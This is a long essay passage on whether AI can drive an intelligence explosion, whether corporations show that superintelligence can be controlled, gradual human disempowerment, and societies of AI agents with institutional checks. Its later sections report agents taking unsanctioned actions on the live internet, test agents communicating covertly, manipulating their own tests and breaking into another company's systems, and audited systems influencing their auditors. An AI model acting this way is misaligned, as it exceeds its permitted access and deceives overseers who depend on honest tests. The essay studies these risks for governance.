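For most of human history there was a slower loop, in which better technology supported more people, who had more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the past million years the population's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the number of people, which is faster than exponential growth. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, recalls a 1960 model that extended this trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but population growth slowed as people chose to have fewer children. Kremer's finding counts against the idea that civilisation has only ever progressed linearly, while the failed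 forecast shows that such a loop can weaken suddenly.

A company can copy a trained AI system onto as many computers as it has. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if AI systems matched expert AI researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Once AI did all the work, even the current pace of efficiency gains would increase this workforce 100-fold within months or years. The US research workforce took seven decades to grow that much.

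Human science may therefore have progressed steadily because the number of scientists grew steadily. Its history gives some evidence about λ and φ, since AI researchers would also duplicate work and use up easy ideas. But it includes no workforce that grew as quickly as the technology it worked on.

Evidence from AI research itself is more relevant. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's study of three AI subfields, which estimated the returns to research effort at 1.2 to 1.9. Like λ + φ, this measure has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. If it stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The estimates are very uncertain, and many other things could slow progress.

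The self-improvement loop doesn't yet seem self-sustaining. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated that for the loop to sustain itself, each one-point gain on an index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimated that the increase has been about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, and found signs that it was rising.

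### Thorstad's doubts

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, rejects the claim that AI's intelligence will grow exponentially or faster until it is orders of magnitude greater than people's. He considers this claim extraordinary and in need of correspondingly strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

One is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easily fooled fish are caught first. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Machines would face the same problem. This seems right, but it doesn't rule out acceleration, because a fast-growing workforce can outweigh falling output per worker, and λ + φ measures the balance between the two.

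Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. The steps that engineers can't speed up limit the pace of the whole process, much as tasks that must be done in order limit how much extra workers can speed up a project. Physical limits will eventually stop growth too. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

Thorstad's last objection is that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and the prediction of protein structures. Chess ratings are a poor example, because the same gains look exponential when measured as odds of winning, though Thorstad could fairly ask why odds are a better measure of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about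 tenfold a year. They leave open whether capabilities will grow linearly over time, exponentially, or somewhere in between.

Thorstad criticises Bostrom for misreading Moore's law. In Bostrom's model of an explosion, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. To support the model, Bostrom supposes that computers improved exponentially with roughly constant research effort, when in fact the effort rose 18-fold. Thorstad is right about the history, but because chip density rose three million-fold, correcting the mistake only lowers λ + φ in the equation above from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives explosive growth. His objection that intelligence doesn't rise in proportion to hardware weakens the model much more.

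These arguments are strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. But even a short burst of growth could matter a great deal. If AI made research ten times faster and never sped it up again, people would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

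### Proofs without laboratories

In 2026 AI solved mathematical problems that had been open for years. Genewein and colleagues include in their list a proof that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also include a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups.

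AI systems also produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. OpenAI generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many in a form that a computer can check.

Human mathematicians had failed to find these proofs, but a different kind of researcher could find them. So a long period without a solution doesn't show that a field has run out of ideas. The bottleneck was the search for an idea, which AI has made much faster. The remaining bottleneck is partly human, since somebody still has to understand a proof and explain it to others.

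Mathematics suits AI unusually well, however, because nobody needs a laboratory to check a proof. These results also don't show that AI is improving itself at an accelerating rate. A proof about fluids doesn't improve the next AI model, although a faster algorithm sometimes can.

### More hypotheses than experiments

In most sciences, somebody has to test ideas in the physical world. Chan and colleagues point out that AI's progress in fields such as biology might have to rely on slower, noisier or costlier feedback than in mathematics or coding. They add that even AI that outperformed people in every field might not speed up technology much, because running experiments, obtaining special materials and complying with regulations all take time.

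This would fit the pattern Chollet described, with the bottleneck moving from having ideas to testing them. Suppose a biologist spends ten weeks planning an experiment and analysing the results, and ten weeks growing cells. If AI does the planning and analysis in an hour, the project still takes about ten weeks, half as long as before. The biologist soon has too few incubators to test all the new ideas.

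A growing backlog of untested hypotheses doesn't mean that science is slowing down. A laboratory that can test only five hypotheses may learn more by choosing the most promising five out of 50 than it did when it had only five to test.

AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and biology. Researchers can test many ideas quickly on a computer, but a large training run can take three months or more. AI systems doing the research would also compete with the experiments for computing power.

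Chan and colleagues think the size of the experiments that AI research needs could decide whether better software alone can cause an intelligence explosion. The limited data suggest that it can't if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. If small experiments predict well what will work at a large scale, computing power may be much less of an obstacle. Nobody outside the AI companies has enough data to tell which is true. Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues both want the companies to disclose how they divide research spending among human staff, experiments and AI systems that do research.

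## Does living with powerful institutions show that superintelligence can be controlled?

People have lived with states, churches and trading companies for centuries. Some writers take this as a reason to fear AI less, while others use the same comparison to argue that people fear the wrong thing.

### Reassuring or alarming?

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws reassurance from existing organisations. It treats an organisation's computers as part of the organisation. On that view, many organisations pursue their goals far better than any person could, and they spend money on analysts, software and AI research to do better still. They already seem to meet the conditions for an intelligence explosion, and the world has survived. The essay responds to the objection that organisations are less versatile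 than people (they rarely compose music, for example) by arguing that only skills relevant to their goals should count.

Despite its title, the essay concludes that we should be concerned if any of these organisations have motives very unlike human ones. One reader replied that organisations suffer from severe diminishing returns, and another answered that they rule the world anyway.

Kuipers also thinks AI poses little risk, but he is more worried about companies. In his dystopian scenario, companies subjugate people, who are no more likely to die out than chickens or dairy cows. He believes people can avoid this, partly because the law already lets a company consider its workers, its customers and the environment, as long as it can justify doing so by the long-term value to shareholders.

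Two science-fiction writers drew the alarming conclusion in December 2017. In a Leipzig talk called *Dude, you broke the Future!*, Charles Stross described companies as "slow AIs". According to Boing Boing (2017), he meant that they show what happens when people build machines to pursue one kind of growth above all moral considerations. Ted Chiang made a similar argument in a BuzzFeed essay, which began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang replied that people have already built machines this single-minded, and "we just call them corporations" (quoted in kottke.org, *Ted Chiang on the similarities between “civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley tech companies”*).

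Both writers thought that technology billionaires were projecting their own businesses onto computers. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes Chiang's claim that the billionaires had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Paul Robert Lloyd quotes another passage in which Chiang found it ironic that people wanted to align AI with human goals when society had done nothing to align Facebook or Amazon with the public good.

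The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted that companies and superintelligent AI would both pursue a goal relentlessly and disregard much of what people value, even if they knew about it. Facebook's employees, for example, know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has little reason to act on this. Alexander didn't see how this similarity was a reason to doubt the danger from AI. He wrote that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody would conclude that stars are the real fusion plants and that there will never be any others. He also pointed out that the fear of superintelligence came from Bostrom in Oxford and Eliezer Yudkowsky before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up.

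Several of Alexander's readers thought he had misunderstood Chiang. They took Chiang to be attacking capitalism, not arguing that AI is safe. That seems a fair reading of at least part of the essay. But if they are right, Chiang gives no reason to worry less about AI, and perhaps a reason to worry more, since companies build it.

However, not every problem with AI comes from the profit motive. *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier on Security, 2026) distinguishes problems of capitalist incentives, such as how energy costs are shared and how publishers are treated, from faults in the models themselves, such as answering confidently without evidence. A model built by a government ministry might well have the same fault.

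### Yudkowsky's comparison

In his Arbital article *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky compared companies point by point with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

Because companies are made up of people, they have most of the general abilities that would make an advanced AI dangerous. They can plan across many fields, understand their own place in the world, and predict people's reactions well enough to deceive them. But they rarely do anything that no human could have anticipated, and outsiders can often see a better strategy than the company's own. For example, a company's share price may fall as soon as it announces a foolish decision, because traders have noticed what the managers missed.

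Companies also put little effort into improving their collective thinking. Hardly any run internal prediction markets, in which employees could bet on whether a product will be ready on time. Yudkowsky suggests the results would embarrass overconfident managers. A company can't redesign its employees' brains, and new procedures meant to improve their joint thinking often just add bureaucracy.

Companies also don't pursue their goals by every available means. An executive may reject a profitable plan because she is afraid of prosecution. If people at a firm arranged the murder of a rival's chief executive, they would risk prison while much of the benefit went to others. Companies hardly ever act against the personal interests of all their directors, employees and shareholders at once, though Yudkowsky can imagine a board manoeuvring itself into pressing a button that turns everyone, including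 the board, into paperclips.

A paperclip maximiser would have none of these limits. It could think much faster than people, rewrite its own algorithms, and make copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. It could also run as one very large mind, whereas a company has to hire more people and get them to communicate. If it thought 1,000 times as fast as a person, a two-month lead over its rivals would give it about 167 years of thinking. In that time it might learn to build its own biological machines or to manipulate people extremely well, and then it would no longer need to bargain with anyone.

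Yudkowsky therefore rejects both conclusions. Anyone who says superintelligence is no more dangerous than a company is assuming that something must be harmless because a milder version of it already exists. People have long lived with campfires, but that doesn't make an exploding star safe. Those who say companies are the real danger are changing the subject, unless they have already shown that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely.

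His argument depends on how many of these differences an actual AI would have. A reader who doubts that one system could get far ahead of all the others will find companies a more useful guide than Yudkowsky does. Existing AI systems have some of the differences:

| Difference from a company | Do current AI systems have it? |
|---|---|
| Faster thinking | Yes, for most desk work. A model can read and summarise a long report in under a minute. |
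| Exact copies | Yes. A developer can run the same trained model on as many computers as it can pay for. |
| Redesigning its own thinking | Partly. AI speeds up the research behind the next model, but probably not yet enough to keep the process going by itself. |
| One larger mind | Partly. Developers train bigger models and let them work longer on hard problems. |
| Ideas no human has had | In some fields, such as Go and mathematics. |
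| A lead that nobody can close | No. Several companies have models of similar ability. |
| No need to bargain with people | No. People still supply the chips and the electricity. |
| A desire to kill all opposition | Nobody has found one, but developers can't yet check a model's goals reliably. |

Speed and copying are the clearest cases. Both could matter a great deal even if AI never has ambitions of its own, because institutions are kept in check partly by their reliance on staff who work at human speed and are hard to replace.

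### Half a century of tobacco

Yudkowsky gives the tobacco industry as an example of companies that behave like psychopaths. By 1950, studies in Britain and the United States had linked smoking with lung cancer. In January 1954 the main American cigarette companies advertised in more than 400 newspapers, promising to support research into the link. For decades they told the public that scientists hadn't settled the question. In 1994 the heads of seven companies testified to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The Justice Department investigated them for perjury but never charged them.

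Much of the evidence that finally damaged the tobacco industry came from people who had worked for it. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that represented the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of internal documents. The documents reached journalists and researchers in 1994 and showed that the company's own lawyer had called nicotine addictive in 1963. Jeffrey Wigand, the company's former head of research, also spoke out. State governments sued to recover the cost of treating smokers, and in 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

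The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 12 per cent in 2022. But tobacco companies still sell cigarettes, and no executive went to prison for deceiving smokers. In 2014 the US Surgeon General estimated that smoking and second-hand smoke had killed more than 20 million Americans since 1964.

People did bring these companies partly under control, but it took about half a century. That record gives little reason to expect that people could control a system capable of doing irreversible damage in a year.

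Four things usually keep an institution in check:

- Its members have other loyalties.
- Its rivals, and the officials who watch it, are about as fast as it is.
- Courts can punish the individuals who run it.
- It needs people's labour and consent.

AI could weaken all four, though not equally.

### Who would leak the documents?

If Brown & Williamson had used AI for its legal work, there might have been no paralegal to smuggle out its papers. A company can dismiss an employee who objects to an order, but it then has to find and train a replacement, and the former employee can talk to a newspaper. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) discusses how people can copy and retrain AI systems, which they can't do with human workers. If a company retrained a model to remove its objection, the company could install the new version everywhere overnight.

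Developers can also train models to refuse illegal orders. A model that reliably did so would be a better safeguard than most employees, who tend to keep quiet, and it would refuse just as firmly in every office that used it. Many firms rent their models, so they couldn't easily retrain them to comply. But society would then depend on the judgment of a few developers instead of the consciences of millions of workers, and it would need some other way to check those developers.

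Rivals would still check each other if they had equally good AI, since two banks with similar systems would be as evenly matched as two banks with similar staff. Courts, unions and parliaments would fall behind unless they used AI too. Competition could also make human supervision a disadvantage. If one firm's managers take a day to approve each decision and another firm lets AI decide in a minute, the slower firm may lose its customers even if its decisions are somewhat better.

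### Nobody to put in prison

The threat of punishment works on a company mainly through the people who run it. Kuipers notes that a company that cares only about money can treat fines as a cost of doing business, and that people can set up dummy companies to hide who is responsible. Finding someone to blame may be even harder when AI makes the decisions.

Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) starts with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List calls this a responsibility gap, and thinks it might not have arisen if the law had held the company itself responsible. He expects similar gaps when an AI system does harm even though its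 makers, owners and regulators all took reasonable care.

List argues that people are not responsible for everything an AI system does just because people made it. Parents largely make their children what they are, yet nobody normally blames them for what their adult children do. People are responsible for an AI system's actions only if they knowingly operated, authorised or designed it, and even then their combined responsibility may fall short of the harm.

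List regards a group agent as a special case of AI that runs on people instead of electronics, so he sets the same three conditions for holding either responsible. The agent must be able to judge right and wrong and act on that judgment, have the information it needs to do so, and have control over its choices. He thinks some companies meet these conditions, since they have ethics committees and compliance departments, and outsiders can challenge their decisions with reasons. In 2021 he thought AI systems did not yet meet them, but saw no reason in principle why they couldn't.

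List proposes that regulators permit powerful organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if their structure makes them fit to bear responsibility. An autonomous AI system would need to meet the same standard, or legal representatives would have to accept full responsibility for what it does, so that nobody could escape blame by saying that "the algorithm did it". Insurance or other assets might be needed to guarantee that somebody can pay for any harm. If a system can't meet the standard but society still wants to use it, List suggests strict liability, which makes the owner or operator pay for harm even if they did nothing wrong. He also discusses a proposal to fit AI systems with an "ethical black box", a recorder like those used to investigate air crashes.

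These rules make sense for a driverless car or a system that diagnoses patients, but they would do less to control a superintelligence. A firm with $10 billion in assets and no insurance loses no more from a trillion-dollar disaster than from a $10 billion one, and if everyone dies, there is nobody left to compensate. A fine deters only those who mind paying it, as managers usually do, and an AI system may not mind. List's scheme also needs a regulator that can refuse a licence and stop any person or AI system that operates without one.

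### When institutions stop needing people

Rulers need people to carry out their orders. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers told to put down protests joined them instead, and the Tsar abdicated within days. Governments also need taxpayers, and companies need workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve human interests partly because they depend on people in these ways, as well as because people vote and choose what to buy.

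If AI can do people's work more cheaply, the dependence weakens. A government that taxes the profits of automated companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy and content. If machines do its policing, officers can no longer refuse to fire on a crowd. Something similar already happens in some countries that live on oil revenue, where rulers rely less on taxpayers and are often less answerable to them. (Norway is a notable exception, but it was a democracy before it found oil.)

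Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. In the past, a society whose ideas made its people unable to work would have lost ground to others, which limited how far harmful ideas could spread. Once the economy doesn't need human workers, that limit disappears, while AI produces more and more of what people read and watch.

Losses in one area could then make it harder to resist losses in another. Companies with few human workers could use their money to influence governments, as tobacco companies have done by lobbying, and the resulting laws could make people matter even less to the economy. This could happen without any AI system seizing power, simply because companies and governments keep choosing whatever works best for them, and people may eventually be unable to reverse it.

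### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the capital, so if AI did all the work and earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. Most people might lose their influence, but a small group would have more than ever. The author finds it hard to see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control, especially if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. The author guesses that everyone losing power even though AI is aligned is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

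Suppose 100 people share a national income of 100 units. Each earns 0.6 in wages, and ten of them also get 4 each from capital they own. Then AI takes over all the work, national income doubles, and the ten owners receive all 200 units. If the government took half of this in tax and divided it equally, everyone would get 1 unit, so even the ninety who own no capital would be better off than before. If it didn't, those ninety would have no income, and they could no longer threaten to strike if the owners refused to pay.

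So the objection may be right that somebody would stay in charge, but that is little comfort to the ninety. People can also own something on paper without controlling it. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't decide how to spend the money. Shareholders and ministers could end up in a similar position if AI made every decision in their name. English kings did notice they were losing power, though, and Charles I fought a civil war to keep his before Parliament's side beheaded him.

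*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises two further objections. The first is that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. The second is that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI, so it may be better to work first on dangers that would arrive suddenly. The second objection is reasonable if people keep enough power to respond. But in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people gradually lose that power while the problem becomes clearer.

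The essay also presents the most convincing version of the threat it can, which its author finds more persuasive than expected. In this version, AI systems don't seek power, but they aren't quite aligned with human interests. Companies compete to sell systems that flatter their users and play down the risks. People who freely use these systems get ahead of more cautious people and come to believe there is nothing wrong with doing so. Those who want honest AI become a shrinking minority.

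Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that such scenarios leave out conflict. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People have often resisted new technologies, and Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology as an open door, which people can choose not to go through. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the major upheaval that the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause before the technology arrives.

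The tobacco case supports Jedlička to some extent, since lawyers, doctors, officials and former employees eventually pushed back. But Jedlička's argument makes the gradual scenario less predictable without showing that the future is safe, because a violent conflict over AI could also do great harm. Resistance would also have the best chance early on, because workers can stop a port or a power station by walking out only while their employer still needs them to run it.

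## Will advanced AI itself work like an institution?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect advanced AI to be a society of agents, in which huge numbers of AI programs carry out tasks and deal with one another and with people. They argue that it is almost certainly wrong to picture advanced AI as one machine, like the imaginary paperclip maximiser, as people usually do when they compare AI with companies. If the paper is right, advanced AI will be a kind of institution, and people will have to govern it like one.

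Evans and colleagues start their argument from history. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, and language then let each generation keep what the last one had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy let people coordinate over longer periods than any one person could manage. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not have to understand the economy he was helping to run. The researchers think each of these leaps came from a new form of social organisation, not from better individual brains. They expect the next one to come from eight billion people working with AI agents that eventually number in the trillions.

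Human progress has also depended on the abilities of individual brains. Our ancestors' brains grew, and as Bostrom pointed out, adding more chimpanzees would not have produced physics. Social organisation has mattered so much to people partly because nobody could enlarge or copy a brain, whereas AI developers can build larger models and copy them.

### Arguments inside one model

Evans and colleagues also cite evidence from inside single AI systems. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Kim, Lai and colleagues (including Evans and Agüera y Arcas) examined the working that two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produced on 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and other subjects. They used another language model to count how often the two models answered their own questions,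 switched viewpoint, set viewpoints against each other or reconciled them.

The researchers compared each reasoning model with an ordinary model built on the same base. On the same problem, and adjusting for text length, DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its counterpart to ask and answer questions, and 21.3 points more likely to switch viewpoint. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 corrected itself about which molecule was involved, while the ordinary model went straight to a wrong answer.

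Reasoning models might do better for other reasons, so Kim and colleagues also changed the amount of conversation directly. In a small model that imitates DeepSeek-R1, they found a feature that becomes active at words such as "Oh!", which express surprise in conversation. They boosted this feature while the model played Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Boosting the feature raised the model's success rate on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and suppressing it lowered the rate to 23.8 per cent. With the boost, the model also checked its results against the target about six more times per puzzle.

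Boosting a randomly chosen conversational feature also helped, but only by about four points more than boosting a random non-conversational one. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from surprise in particular, and perhaps from the checking that follows it.

In another experiment, a small model learned Countdown by trial and reward. It was rewarded for correct answers and layout, not for conversation. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58 per cent, and its working increasingly read like an argument with itself. Kim and colleagues also gave some models practice dialogues before this training, and others monologues about the same problems with the same correct answers. After 40 steps of training, the models that had started with dialogues solved about 38 per cent of puzzles and the others 28 per cent. With a second small model, the figures were 40 and 18 per cent after 150 steps.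 The original model, which had no practice of either kind, eventually caught up with its dialogue-trained version by developing the same habits.

These results make it likely that arguing with itself helps a model reason. Evans and colleagues go further and write that this explains reasoning models' advantage on hard problems. But the experiments that changed the models' behaviour used small models, mostly on one arithmetic game. They also don't show that several agents are better than one, because a single network produced all the voices. Kim and colleagues take no side on whether the model simulates a group or a single mind imagining a group.

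### Collective stupidity

Petter Holme points out in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a friendly reply to Evans and his colleagues, that groups can also make people stupider. He takes the diminishing returns in science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't simply grow with the size of the group. He suggests that groups' clever and stupid tendencies may now cancel out, so that neither people nor AI agents trained on their work could get much further, but he doesn't claim to know this. The mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 are evidence against this idea, at least in mathematics, though they don't show that groups of agents outperform single ones.

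Holme also thinks people should stop basing such arguments on human society (as he admits he has just done), because AI may soon stop resembling people. He distrusts promises of a coming breakthrough from people with a vested interest in it. The three people who wrote the society-of-agents essay all have posts at Google, which is a reason to check their evidence carefully.

Some experiments support his worry. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes a test with ten copies of a small reasoning model. The copies either debated, seeing one another's answers over three rounds, or each reviewed its own answer alone. At first, 75 per cent of the questions had a correct answer from at least one copy. This share fell to 73 per cent after debate, because some copies abandoned correct answers that no other copy had given, and stayed at 75 per cent after solitary review. On another set of questions,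 debate improved the group's overall accuracy but lowered this share from 93 to 91 per cent, while solitary review raised it to 94 per cent. These differences are small, and a larger sample might change them.

A group's answer can also look better than its reasoning. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) criticises researchers for measuring whether debate improves answers and then concluding that it improves reasoning. When copies of a model debate, their written arguments often aren't what produced the answer, so reading agents' discussions may not be a reliable way to supervise them.

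### Sixteen clue cards

Groups of agents do much better when they have good rules for sharing information. Han tested this with a puzzle that has 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards. Each card gives one logical constraint, such as "the answer is neither K nor E", and no single card is enough to solve the puzzle.

Four copies of a small language model, with 8 billion parameters, each received four different cards and copied them into a standard form. Software checked each record against the original card and put the valid ones into a shared table. In a fifth call, the small model read the table and gave the answer. A model with 70 billion parameters had the same cards and the same number of calls, but no shared table. The small models answered correctly every time. Their accuracy was 58 percentage points higher than the large model's (95 per cent confidence interval 44 to 72), which implies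 that the large model was right about 42 per cent of the time.

The puzzle resembles the choice between Ann and Bob, in which a group knows enough to choose well but nobody puts the facts together. The small models' success depended on how many of the decisive clues reached the table:

| How Han dealt the cards | Decisive clues in the table | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three workers, two cards each | 36% | 26% |
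| Three workers, four cards each, some repeated | 76% | 96% |
| Four workers, four different cards each | 100% | 100% |

Han also looked for conditions in which such rules stop helping, using several other tasks:

- **The rule relies on something nobody can check.** In a simulation with some dishonest reporters, auditing a tenth of the reports raised accuracy from 26.5 to 53.5 per cent. When an audit could not tell a false report from a true one, penalties of any size made no difference.
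- **A stronger system can do the work itself.** On three tasks that involved outdated records, choosing experts and strategic reporting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed them less than DeepSeek V3.2, which still gained a lot. In a separate test of finding evidence, a trained search tool beat a hand-designed one by 7 points.
- **The last model can't use what the group produces.** With exactly the same evidence, answers were 6.7 points less accurate when the model received it as a structured shared record instead of an ordered list of passages.

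So a small model with good rules can beat a larger one, but that doesn't mean organisation generally beats intelligence. Newer models will probably need fewer such rules for tasks they can work out alone, but no model can deduce what is on a card that nobody shows it.

### A market, a library or an agent?

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which James Evans also co-wrote, argues that a single large model is less like an agent than like a market, a bureaucracy or a library catalogue. A price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a shopper can use it without knowing how the product is made. A language model summarises an enormous body of writing, and can also rearrange it. On this view, somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

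Such summaries always leave something out. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key figures and paid little attention to the housing market. Farrell and colleagues expect language models to be least accurate in situations that are rare in their training data or entirely new.

Farrell and Cosma Shalizi restated the argument in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*. They call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

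However, companies now build agents out of these models, and agents, unlike library catalogues, can take actions. Software gives a model a task and some tools, carries out the actions it proposes, shows it the results and repeats the process. The UK's AI Security Institute gave such agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. According to the institute's report, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "AI"*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet, spread across 10 of those runs. Seventeen of the actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.

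*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a larger case. In July 2026 about 1,200 agents were taking part in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, supposedly in isolation. They found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, sharing discoveries and dividing up tasks. They also organised efforts to manipulate their own tests. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the tests worked.

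One of Pettit's conditions for agency is pursuing goals in circumstances that nobody planned for, and these systems did that. Farrell and colleagues accepted that future AI might be more like an agent, but thought that making large models bigger would not produce such an AI. With tools and further training, models have already become much more agent-like than the researchers' comparison suggests. Their expectation about new situations also fits badly with the mathematical proofs of 2026.

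Their comparison still helps us ask who gains from how a system summarises the world. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed poor grain with just enough good grain to reach a higher grade, at the farmers' expense. A model's categories could favour its owner in a similar way, whether or not the model is an agent.

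### How a group of agents might become superintelligent

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who say a superintelligence must outperform large groups of experts, consider a society of agents one of four routes to superintelligence. The others are larger models, new kinds of algorithm and AI that improves AI. All four could happen at once.

The social route has several versions. One is a fully automated corporation, which might be a group agent with goals that differ from its members' goals. Another is an economy in which agents trade services, respond to prices and together find solutions that no participant understands. A third is a centralised organisation, perhaps made entirely of copies of one agent.

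The centralised version would be very hard to run with people. A chief executive would need about eight years of working days to give each of 100,000 employees ten minutes. An AI chief executive might be able to talk to all of them directly, so the organisation would need fewer layers of managers.

Genewein and colleagues leave many questions open. Scientists don't understand well how abilities emerge when many agents interact. Human groups benefit from specialisation, but nobody knows how far copies of one model with different instructions can get the same benefit. It is also unclear how to steer such a group or stop a persuasive falsehood from spreading through it. *The Cost of Consensus* suggests that simply letting the copies talk to each other won't be enough.

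### Roles, audits and separated powers

Developers have mostly aligned models by training them on people's ratings of their answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose what they call institutional alignment, in which agents have defined roles and check one another. A court, for example, can work with any competent judge because everybody knows what a judge is supposed to do.

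They also want governments to have AI systems that check the ones used by companies and other branches of government. A labour department's system might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's system might examine whether a government agency's risk assessments are constitutional. People would work alongside AI in these institutions.

Törnberg distinguishes what a group of agents can do from whether it serves purposes that people have set. Törnberg also proposes more detailed rules for AI systems that do research. Anyone running an agent would have to earn credits by reviewing other work before submitting papers. Where possible, reviewers would use different families of models and record their judgments before seeing anyone else's. Authors could appeal, and people would decide research priorities and which risks are acceptable.

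The requirement for different models matters because copies can miss the same faults. Suppose an auditor misses a certain kind of fault 10 per cent of the time. Three auditors with independent errors would all miss it once in 1,000 cases. Three copies with the same blind spots would all miss it once in ten, and their agreement would make the result look more reliable than it is.

Audited systems may also learn to influence their auditors. Farrell and Shalizi describe how Chinese provincial officials distort the statistics that decide their promotions. If their superiors start to rely on AI-written reports, the officials can direct subordinates to write documents that influence the AI. An AI system under audit could do the same to its auditor. Han's simulation suggests that severe penalties won't help if the auditor can't recognise a false report.

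Institutional alignment therefore can't fully replace efforts to give each system good aims. Human courts also depend on most judges being reasonably honest, and a court in which every official secretly wanted the same wrong verdict would be a poor safeguard. Törnberg accepts that rules designed for people may not work for AI agents, and wants researchers to test them by putting matched groups of agents under different rules.

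### Do safe parts make a safe whole?

Agents that each do what their users want can still cause harm together. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine AI assistants that make extra restaurant bookings to keep their users' options open. Suppose a town has 30 tables and 20 parties who want to eat out, and each party's assistant holds two tables until the last moment. The first 15 assistants take all 30 tables, so five parties stay at home even though 15 tables are empty.

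An assistant that gave up its spare booking would free only one table and might disappoint its user. A limit of one booking per party would solve the problem without changing any assistant's aims. Ignoring the other diners could be called a failure of alignment, but even an assistant that cared about everybody would need some way to know what the other assistants were going to do.

Trivedi and colleagues also give real examples. Pricing programs have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicitly communicating, and automated trading contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Testing each program separately would probably not have revealed either problem, because both arise only when programs interact.

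A group can also be safer than its members. Han's audits made a group more accurate even though some of its members were dishonest. Safety tests therefore need to cover groups of agents and the rules they work under, as well as individual models.

### A system nobody aligned

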